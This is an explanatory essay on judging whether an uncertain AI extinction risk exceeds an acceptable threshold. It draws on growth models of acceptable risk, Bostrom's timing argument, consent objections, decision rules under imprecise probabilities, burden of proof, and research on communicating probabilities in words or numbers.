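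*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The result depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses value, which Jones represents by a number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, every doubling halves the remaining distance to an upper limit on well-being.

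In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as

g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. The first year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and brings 10%.

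As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, and by then people consume 55 times as much and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2%. But if the AI carries a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, and society should never start using it at any of these values of γ. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

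In the second model, society chooses once between adopting the AI, with a one-off chance of immediate extinction, and carrying on with growth of 2% a year. The AI raises growth to 10% a year or, in an extreme version, makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

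| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 and v is 6, infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk because people today already have six-sevenths of the well-being that any amount of wealth could give them. If they would otherwise stay as rich as they are, infinite wealth would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which halves the limit. If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on values of γ above 1.

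Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, which is why they raise the limits so much. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and changed nothing else, and people valued all years equally, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones lowers the discount rate, which sets how much less later benefits count, the limit for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With longer lives, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, partly because a lower death rate makes the model's population grow faster forever.

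In Jones's calculation, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to stricter limits.

### Why a similar model gives a much stricter limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same kind of calculation but assumes faster growth, which should make AI more attractive. In its main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, future benefits lose 3% of their value each year, and γ is 1.5. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is still only 0.28%. This limit rises to 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2. When γ is 2, Jones's limit for 10% growth without longer lives is 4.9%.

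The gap comes mainly from how close people today are to the ceiling in each model. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at the consumption level needed for bare survival, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 1.5, people are therefore at 99.5% of the ceiling and have almost nothing left to gain. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with 6 and changing nothing else would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

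Jones's value has better support as a measure of what people want for themselves, since economists estimate it from what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. Someone could defend a much higher value for extinction because it destroys more than the lives of the people who die, but that moral claim needs its own argument and should not enter the calculation through a choice of units.

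Another of Growiec and Prettner's results depends less on this choice. Even if γ is 1, which makes people most willing to gamble of the values they consider, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, it would still be worth giving up about 80%. So a risk can be worth taking if the only alternative is to give up AI, and still be worth spending a huge amount to reduce.

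If the analyst adopted any of Jones's limits, she could not call the risk unacceptably high across her whole range. Her lowest figure, 0.1%, is below every limit in the table, although her best guess of 5% is just above the 4.9% limit for γ = 2 when lifespans don't increase.

### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that critics of AI compare it with a safe alternative that does not exist. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cure. Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier work on existential risk, compares building superintelligence to performing a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

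His simplest calculation counts only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing additional years less when they already expect many, using a typical estimate from health economics. Applied to this calculation, that estimate lowers the 97% only to about 93%.

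The 97% figure is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The calculation's largest omission is future generations. It also compares launching now only with never launching, but most people who want a delay hope to launch later at lower risk.

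Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers how long humanity should wait if other dangers could destroy it in the meantime. As Bostrom summarises the rule, the best time to launch is when safety is improving only as fast as those other dangers accumulate. Suppose safety research cuts the launch risk x by a tenth of its current value each year, and h is the yearly chance of losing everything by waiting. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

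0.1x = h(1 − x), or x = h/(0.1 + h)

If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, h, is 0.1%, people should wait until the risk x has fallen to about 1%. Falling to that level from 20% would take about 30 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

For someone who cares only about people alive now, h is roughly those people's average yearly chance of dying. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of the population. With that rate, the same formula gives a launch risk of about 7%. Bostrom's timing models assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would give a launch risk of 20%. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is about three times the actual death rate. His models therefore exaggerate the harm of a short delay, though they exaggerate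 less for long delays because more of today's population grows old.

Even so, some delay is often optimal in Bostrom's models. When the initial risk is substantial, the best wait is usually a few years. It is longer if the risk is very high and safety improves slowly, and if the risk is extreme and hardly falls, it is best never to launch. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

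Results of this kind are easy to get wrong. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had kept the model from finding the best pause length, and that pausing was the best choice in some cases after all.

A real pause might also fail to provide the safety a model assumes. Bostrom lists ways it could fail, such as development moving to less careful countries or secret military projects. Computing power could also keep accumulating during the pause, making later progress sudden and more dangerous. On the other side, Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes, since it could help people design deadly pathogens as well as vaccines. They also think the risk from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the other risks it might reduce.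 If they are right, reducing those other risks is a weak reason to hurry, and the case for speed depends mostly on saving people who would die while waiting.

### What surveys can show about acceptable risk

Surveys about AI usually ask people how likely a catastrophe is, and seldom how high a risk they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is typical. Members of the public use a slider starting at 0% to estimate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two". They later say whether society should speed up AI, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely.

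A person's two answers together give some evidence of their limit. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and wants an indefinite pause may have a limit below 5%, while someone who gives the same figure and wants to speed up may have a higher one. But the second question is about the risks of advanced AI in general, so the person who wants a pause might be worried about unemployment or fraud. The person who wants to speed up might think that slowing down would only put more reckless developers in the lead.

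A direct question about acceptable risk would have to say what people get in return. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He guesses that they would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would dismiss the question as absurd. Others might say "1%" because it sounds small. A follow-up could test this by asking whether they think extinction is 99 times as bad as the promised benefit is good, which is what an answer of 1% implies under the break-even formula.

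In a study that Bostrom cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. An economist who chooses a value of life for eight billion people could also underestimate how much those people value their remaining time.

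Even a good survey would show only what risk its respondents would accept for themselves, not whether they have the right to impose that risk on children, people who answered differently or anyone born later.

### Consent and the distribution of risk

Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks his own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström thinks the developers should first get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He also objects to leaving out future generations, since many people alive today care what happens to them.

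Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives them. Suppose AI would give everyone another 20 years of life if it succeeded and kill everyone if it failed. An 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain years of life on average at any risk below 71%, since 20/(20 + 8) is 0.71. A 10-year-old with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22%. A 50% risk would therefore be worth taking for the 80-year-old but not for the 10-year-old.

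Differences in wealth have a similar effect. In Jones's simpler model, with γ at 2 and an extinction risk of 2% a year, the average American should refuse to run the AI. But a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to poorer people, and anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average should be willing to run it. Most people in the world are below that level. A strict limit based on American incomes might therefore deny them a gamble they would choose. However, the model assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. If most of the money goes to the owners of AI companies, poor people face the same risk of extinction for a much smaller gain.

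One reply to the consent objection, suggested by Bostrom's argument, is that every policy imposes some risk. Nobody asked the terminally ill whether they agree to a ban on technology that might save them. If a majority votes to wait, some of the minority will die waiting, just as a vote to go ahead would expose unwilling people to a risk of extinction. Consent therefore cannot mean giving every person a veto, because then neither policy would be permissible.

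It does not show that the two policies need consent equally. People who launch a dangerous system create a new risk for others, while people who wait leave others exposed to ageing and disease, which nobody imposed on them. Most legal systems treat killing someone as worse than failing to rescue them. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject this distinction, but many people accept it. For them, the break-even probability is at most an upper limit on the risk a developer may impose without consent.

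Waiting also leaves more room to correct a mistake. A society that waits too long can still change its mind, although that does not help the people who died in the meantime. After an extinction, nobody is left to reconsider the decision or receive compensation.

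## Judging whether an uncertain risk exceeds the threshold

The analyst now has a range for the risk and several limits to choose from. Comparing the range with a limit takes little arithmetic, but both must describe the same thing, and the answer isn't obvious when the limit falls inside the range.

### Putting the risk and the limit in the same terms

Her range of 0.1% to 40% comes from Carlsmith, so it is the chance that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power and that this is an existential catastrophe. HSE's limits are for deaths, so if she uses one, she assumes either that the catastrophe would kill everyone or that losing the future is at least as bad as dying, and she should say which.

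The periods also have to match. Her range covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, while many limits are yearly. If the danger is the same every year, a total risk of R over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 49,000) for the low end of her range and about 1% for the top. She can also convert the limit instead. The table uses HSE's level for a broadly acceptable risk, a 1% limit that suits someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times the benefit, and the 50% that Jones's reasoning allows for doubling everyone's lifespan.

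| Limit | Limit over 49 years | Where the range of 0.1% to 40% lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year | 0.0049% | Wholly above | Exceeds the limit |
| 1% in total | 1% | On both sides | None |
| 50% in total | 50% | Wholly below | Within the limit |

The same range gives three different verdicts, depending only on the limit.

The danger from AI will probably change from year to year, but a total risk of at least 0.1% over 49 years still means that at least one year exceeds the limit of 1 in a million. If every year stayed within the limit, the total could not exceed 49 in a million. A low total is less informative. A risk of 40 in a million over the whole period would meet the limit if spread evenly, but would be 40 times the limit if it all fell in one year.

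### When a more precise number would change nothing

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

p_t = 1/(1 + B/H)

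where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who can say only that the probability is somewhere between 20% and 70% should treat the patient, and she would do the same if she knew it was 43%.

If a test is available, there are two thresholds. Imagine that treatment is worth 9 units to a sick patient and costs a healthy one 1 unit. A test costs 0.1 units, detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. If p is the probability of disease, the average gains are:

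- **Treat nobody:** 0
- **Test, and treat if the result is positive:** 8.3p − 0.3
- **Treat everybody:** 10p − 1

Testing is best when the probability of disease is between 3.6% and 41%. Below that range, the doctor should send the patient home, and above it she should treat without testing. The National Academies describe an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at any probability above 50% doesn't need this test, because she would treat after either result.

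The analyst can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop refining her estimate. Her limit is 0.01%, so a study that narrowed her range to between 1% and 10% would not change the verdict. A study is worth paying for only if it might show that the risk is below the limit. If there is a 2% chance of that, and the finding would bring 100 units of benefit by allowing a safe project to go ahead, she should pay at most 2 units for the study.

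Climate scientists already state how sure they are that an uncertain quantity lies above or below a threshold. The IPCC's best estimate of the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C. It also finds that the warming is virtually certain to be above 1.5°C (high confidence) and very likely to be below 5°C (medium confidence), as Hill (2025) notes in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*. Someone whose plans depend only on whether the warming exceeds 1.5°C doesn't need a better estimate, but one would be very useful to someone who needs to know whether it exceeds 3.5°C.

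Precision still matters for decisions that depend on the size of the risk. A measure that halves the risk of an AI catastrophe would remove 0.05 percentage points if the risk is at the bottom of the analyst's range and 20 if it is at the top. The measure could be worth 400 times as much at the top as at the bottom, so knowing only that the risk is "unacceptably high" isn't enough to decide how much to spend.

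According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. One possible reason is that the original model did not explicitly account for what patients care about. Suppose a treatment carries a 1% risk of serious harm and prevents 80% of the harm from a disease that seriously harms a quarter of the people who have it. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability that the patient has the disease is above 0.01/(0.8 × 0.25), or 5%, but this threshold rises to 10% for a patient who minds harm from the treatment twice as much as harm from the disease. A calculated limit for AI could likewise seem wrong to people because it leaves out something they value.

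Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. This is an easy mistake to make when assessing AI risk. Carlsmith's figure already includes a 5% chance that losing power would not be a catastrophe. If the analyst also sets a more lenient limit because humanity might fare well under AI, she counts that possibility twice.

### When the range crosses the limit

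If the limit is 1%, the analyst cannot say whether the risk is above or below it, but someone still has to decide whether the project goes ahead.

The most common method is to compare the mean estimate of the risk with the threshold. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, advises people without firm probabilities to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best. Engineers who assess earthquakes and other natural hazards mostly use the mean (Zanetti 2023, *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). They collect several models, ask experts how likely each is to be correct, and average the models' results, weighted by those probabilities.

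For the analyst, the mean depends mainly on the top of her range. If she gives a weight of w to 40% and the rest to 0.1%, the mean is

0.1% + 39.9% × w

which passes 1% once w exceeds about 2.3%. To stay within the limit, she would have to be almost 98% sure that the high figure is wrong, even with all the remaining weight on her lowest figure. Some engineers use the 85th or 90th percentile instead of the mean, and this can reverse the verdict. If w is 5%, the mean is 2.1%, but the 90th percentile is only 0.1%. That makes percentiles a poor choice for a catastrophe whose danger lies mostly in the unlikely cases.

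Zanetti objects that the weights are more precise than the evidence justifies. Experts often describe a model's reliability only in words, and whoever converts the words into numbers can push the result up or down. Experts who cannot give a precise probability of an earthquake may also be unable to give a precise probability that a model is right. This is a serious problem when the verdict depends on small differences in the weights, but it matters less here if the analyst is sure that the right weight for 40% is well above or well below 2.3%.

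She could avoid weights by using the worst credible probability. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this rule to a game against an opponent who picks whichever probabilities hurt the player most. Her worst credible probability is 40 times the limit, so she would refuse the project.

If a risk has to stay below the threshold on every credible model, one extreme estimate can determine the result. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (2024), the philosopher Richard Bradley considers an insurer that has to hold enough money to keep its chance of ruin below a fixed limit. The most cautious insurer holds enough to meet the limit on every credible model. If it would need $2 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion under three hurricane models, it holds $9 billion, and adding a fourth model could raise that figure but never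 lower it. An assessment for Florida in 2007 used 972 models, while one leading firm bases its preferred forecast on 13. Bradley points out that every rule of this type needs a way to decide which probabilities to include, and that theorists have given this question little attention.

A less cautious insurer can take a weighted average of the highest and lowest probabilities, with more weight on the highest if it is more pessimistic. The analyst's arithmetic is the same as for the mean, so she would refuse the project if she gave the highest probability a weight above 2.3%. But the weight now describes her attitude to uncertainty instead of her beliefs about AI.

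Under a unanimity rule, a decision-maker prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in her set. If success is worth 1 unit and catastrophe is worth −99, going ahead has an expected value of 1 − 100p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. If her set includes both 0.1% and 40%, the expected value is 0.9 units at the first and −39 at the second, so the rule recommends neither going ahead nor refusing. The rule describes her evidence accurately but leaves the decision to someone else.

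### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) argues that the worst-case rule is too cautious for small decisions, because it uses the same set of probabilities for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion bet. Hill proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confident people should be in a belief before relying on it.

In this approach, a person has several nested ranges and is more confident in the wider ones. Hill compares the ranges to widening circles of a scientific community, from the leading scientists to all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone in the field. A claim deserves more confidence when the whole community accepts it than when only the leading scientists agree on it.

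A regulator with a limit of 1% might have these ranges for the risk from a project:

| Confidence | Range | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% to 0.7% | Wholly below |
| Medium | 0.1% to 3% | On both sides |
| High | 0.01% to 40% | On both sides |

If the worst outcome were a loss people could repair, the regulator might rely on the first range and approve the project. If everyone might die, she would have to use the last range. Hill's approach only selects the range, so it works with either decision rule. With the last range, she would refuse the project under the worst-case rule and have no answer under the unanimity rule. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2016), LSE's Bradley similarly advises policymakers to act more cautiously when a lot is at stake and information is sparse.

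This approach usefully separates beliefs from values. Experts can supply the ranges and say how confident they are in each, while policymakers decide how much confidence a decision requires. Two regulators could agree on all three ranges and still disagree about the project because one is more willing to rely on uncertain beliefs.

But this approach does little to prevent excessive caution about extinction. Because the stakes are so high, the regulator always uses her widest range of probabilities, and a single extreme estimate can again determine the outcome. She also has to judge which probabilities are too far-fetched to include, because a range containing every probability consistent with the evidence would be too wide to be useful. In Hill's example, a million balls are drawn from an urn of black and white balls, and half of them are black. The evidence still strictly rules out only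 0 and 100% as the chance of drawing black.

The regulator may also be counting the severity of the catastrophe twice. She set a strict limit because extinction would be very bad, and she requires extra confidence for the same reason. She can defend this if she cares separately about how high a risk is and how sure she is of it, but she should make both choices openly. High stakes can also count against a ban. If a ban would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures, the beliefs that justify it also need strong support.

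### Assigning the burden of proof

When the evidence does not settle whether a risk is too high, a society can decide in advance which side has to prove its case. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms do the reverse with possible heart attacks, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing an existential risk is much worse than a false alarm, so anyone who wants to dismiss one must meet a very high standard of proof.

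How likely a danger has to be before people act also depends on what they are asked to do about it. If a response costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds roughly C/L. For a catastrophe that would cost a million units:

| Response | Cost | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A study | 1 unit | 1 in a million |
| Strict safety rules | 100 units | 0.01% |
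| A ban | 10,000 units | 1% |

If the safety rules and the ban would each remove the danger, and the study would lead to its removal, then every probability in the analyst's range is high enough to justify the study and the safety rules, but the ban remains in doubt. Price's argument is therefore strongest for investigating a warning, which costs little, and weaker for banning a technology.

Tonn and Stiefel also match the response to the evidence, using six levels of action and lower and upper probabilities of extinction. They connect the levels to three views of what people owe future generations, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintaining options. In a scheme like theirs, the lower probability could determine what people should do now, and the upper one what they should prepare to do if the evidence gets worse. Given the costs in the table, the analyst would introduce the safety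 rules now and prepare a ban.

Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Applying this limit requires deciding what corresponds to a flight. If each release of a new AI system counts as one flight, and companies release a thousand systems a year, the limit allows a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

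Price also considers the objection that someone could stop any activity by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. He replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply works for AI if the experts' figures deserve some weight, but it gives no general rule for dealing with tiny probabilities.

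Changing who bears the burden of proof does not change the evidence. A government that halts a project because its developers have not shown it to be safe still cannot say that the risk is above the limit.

### Whether evidence too weak for a number is too weak for a verdict

A critic might object that if the evidence is too poor to tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, it must also be too poor to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.001% risk, and the analyst's verdict depends on telling the second pair apart.

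We can sometimes know that a risk exceeds a threshold without being able to give it a single probability. In one of Hill's examples, an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. The chance of drawing a black ball could be anything from 10% to 80%. The evidence doesn't favour any figure in that range, but the chance is certainly above a threshold of 5%.

Something similar can happen with real risks. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that the engineers he had asked put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. As Price notes, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. But even if they had overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the actual risk would have been about 1 in 10,000, still ten times the managers'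 target.

The objection succeeds when the low end of the range depends on the same weak judgements as the single probability. Carlsmith's 0.1% is the product of six low-end credences. If each were a third lower, the product would be less than 0.009%, which is below the analyst's limit. A critic who doubts that anyone can judge the six credences that precisely can fairly doubt the verdict as well as the 5%. With Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, all six credences would have to be about 50 times lower to change the verdict, so it would be much more secure, but only because the limit is so strict.

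The analyst can also defend the floor by asking her critic what justifies the confidence that a lower risk would require. In the model that counts four ways to survive, the risk is below 0.01% only if each way works more than 90% of the time on average, even after the earlier ones have failed. If the critic replies that he has no estimate, she has not shown that the risk is above her limit. But he also can't claim that the risk is acceptable, because the evidence would then be too weak to support either verdict.

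Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. In later work, they ask what society should do if such methods indicate that the risk is too high. The analyst could likewise make her claim conditional, writing that the risk exceeds 0.01% if her six low-end credences are sound, so that readers know which judgements to dispute.

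### What the verdict cannot decide

Suppose the analyst also studies engineered diseases and estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from them at 0.02% to 3% over the same period. Both risks are above her limit of 0.01%, so she calls both unacceptably high. Giving both the same label doesn't help a government that can afford to tackle only one decide which to choose.

The government also can't choose between programmes just by knowing which risk is larger. If her best guesses are 5% for AI and 0.5% for engineered diseases, a programme that removes a hundredth of the AI risk lowers the total by only 0.05 percentage points, while one that halves the risk from engineered diseases lowers it by 0.25. If they cost the same, the second is the better use of the money. The government needs to know how much each programme would change the risk, which a threshold statement doesn't include.

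Sometimes the analyst can compare measures without settling on a single number. In the earlier example of two credible accounts of the future, regulation halved the risk under both, so she could recommend it without knowing which account was right. If regulation lowered the risk under one account and raised it under the other, she would need to know how likely each account was.

Calling a risk unacceptably high is also little help when every option exceeds the limit. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the choice between using a technology that might destroy civilisation and suffering through life without it. Going without the technology may also carry an existential risk. If building advanced AI carried a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, and not building it left a 1% risk from diseases that AI could have prevented, both options would exceed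 the analyst's limit a hundredfold or more. Under Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰, the risk from asteroids alone would make doing nothing unacceptable.

People whose two options are both unacceptably risky still have to choose, so they have to compare how dangerous the options are and what each would bring. A third option, such as delaying AI while improving defences against disease, might be better than both. Calling the first two unacceptable gives people a reason to look for a third, but they have to estimate how much risk would remain to know whether it is an improvement.

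## Choosing between words and numbers

An analyst who has reached a verdict has to word it so that readers understand what she means. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told the president only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed.

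### How people read words for probability

A phrase like "fair chance" or "very unlikely" is a verbal probability, a likelihood expressed in words. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, found that even the people who choose such phrases can disagree about what they mean. In 1951 his office warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he criticised such vagueness and divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who were comfortable with numbers, and "poets", who were not.

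One remedy is to give each word a fixed numerical range, as the IPCC does. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers then understand the words as intended. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible. One group had no guide to the words, a second could open the IPCC's table of ranges at any time, and two others saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

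For the first two groups, the table below gives the share of readers whose lowest and highest values were both within the IPCC's range.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% would fail it. But the readers' best estimates were often outside the IPCC's ranges too, and were too close to 50%. In both groups, about half of the readers gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%. The researchers also made some sentences needlessly hard to follow by rewording them with double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent.

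In 2014 Budescu and other researchers reported a similar experiment with readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then, only 40% of readers gave figures that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu suggested that some readers' own opinions about the climate affected their answers.

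Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range beside a word when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". A scale can also be based on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood such scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

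These results suggest that words make extreme probabilities seem more moderate. If the analyst writes that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely", meaning 5%, many readers will think she means more than 10%. If a colleague writes that it is "very likely", meaning 95%, many readers will think he means about 70%.

The severity of an event can also affect how people read a probability word. In some experiments, people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse. But readers could instead suspect exaggeration and discount the warning. Patt and Schrag (2003) found that severity affects both writers and readers, and feared that the public might underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Analysts therefore cannot assume that readers will understand "unlikely" the same way in a sentence about extinction as in one about heat waves.

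Even readers who know the IPCC's scale could not tell from it whether a risk exceeds her limit of 0.01%. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1%, so it covers both a risk of one in a billion and a risk of 0.9%, which is 90 times her limit.

### How much accuracy forecasts lose in words

Words could be good enough if forecasters can't make finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions on subjects such as elections, China's economic growth and North Korean nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and recalculated the Brier scores, which measure squared error. With seven equal categories, for example, every forecast from 0 to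 14% becomes about 7%.

The table shows how much the average error rose.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ones, from US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ones | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, like saying only "we judge" that something is true | 31.4% | 562.0% |

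The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, and rounding changes this to 7%. The squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.0049, about 12 times as high, but both forecasts were good. Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy when they use a well-chosen set of seven words instead of numbers.

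The results for forecasts between 0 and 14% are the most relevant to rare catastrophes. Rounding these forecasts into the lowest of seven equal categories raised superforecasters' error by 86% on average. Across all forecasters, it raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median error. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision was especially valuable for very rare events. These results support his claim for superforecasters but not for forecasters in general.

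People don't seem to need a special talent for numbers to benefit from precision. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill, education and numeracy did not predict how finely people could distinguish between probabilities. Those who answered more questions, worked in teams or had an hour's training in probability did better, so Kent's "poets" could probably learn to use numbers too.

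### Whether numbers make people overconfident

Many intelligence officials avoid numbers because they fear that a figure will look more scientific than it is. A 2007 US intelligence report on Iraq said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes two experiments that tested whether this fear is justified.

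In the first, people read about proposed operations, such as rescuing hostages, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the probabilities in words or in numbers. If anything, numbers made people more cautious. Support was 0.45 points lower with numbers among 1,458 people recruited online, and 0.81 points lower among 199 students on a military course, who read only about the hostage rescue. Among 208 officials at the US National War College, it was 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information.

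The hostage scenario suggests one reason for the caution. In one version, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" that troops could rescue them if they were. The numerical version gave these probabilities as 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives only a 52% chance of success, which is easy to miss when the probabilities are given in words.

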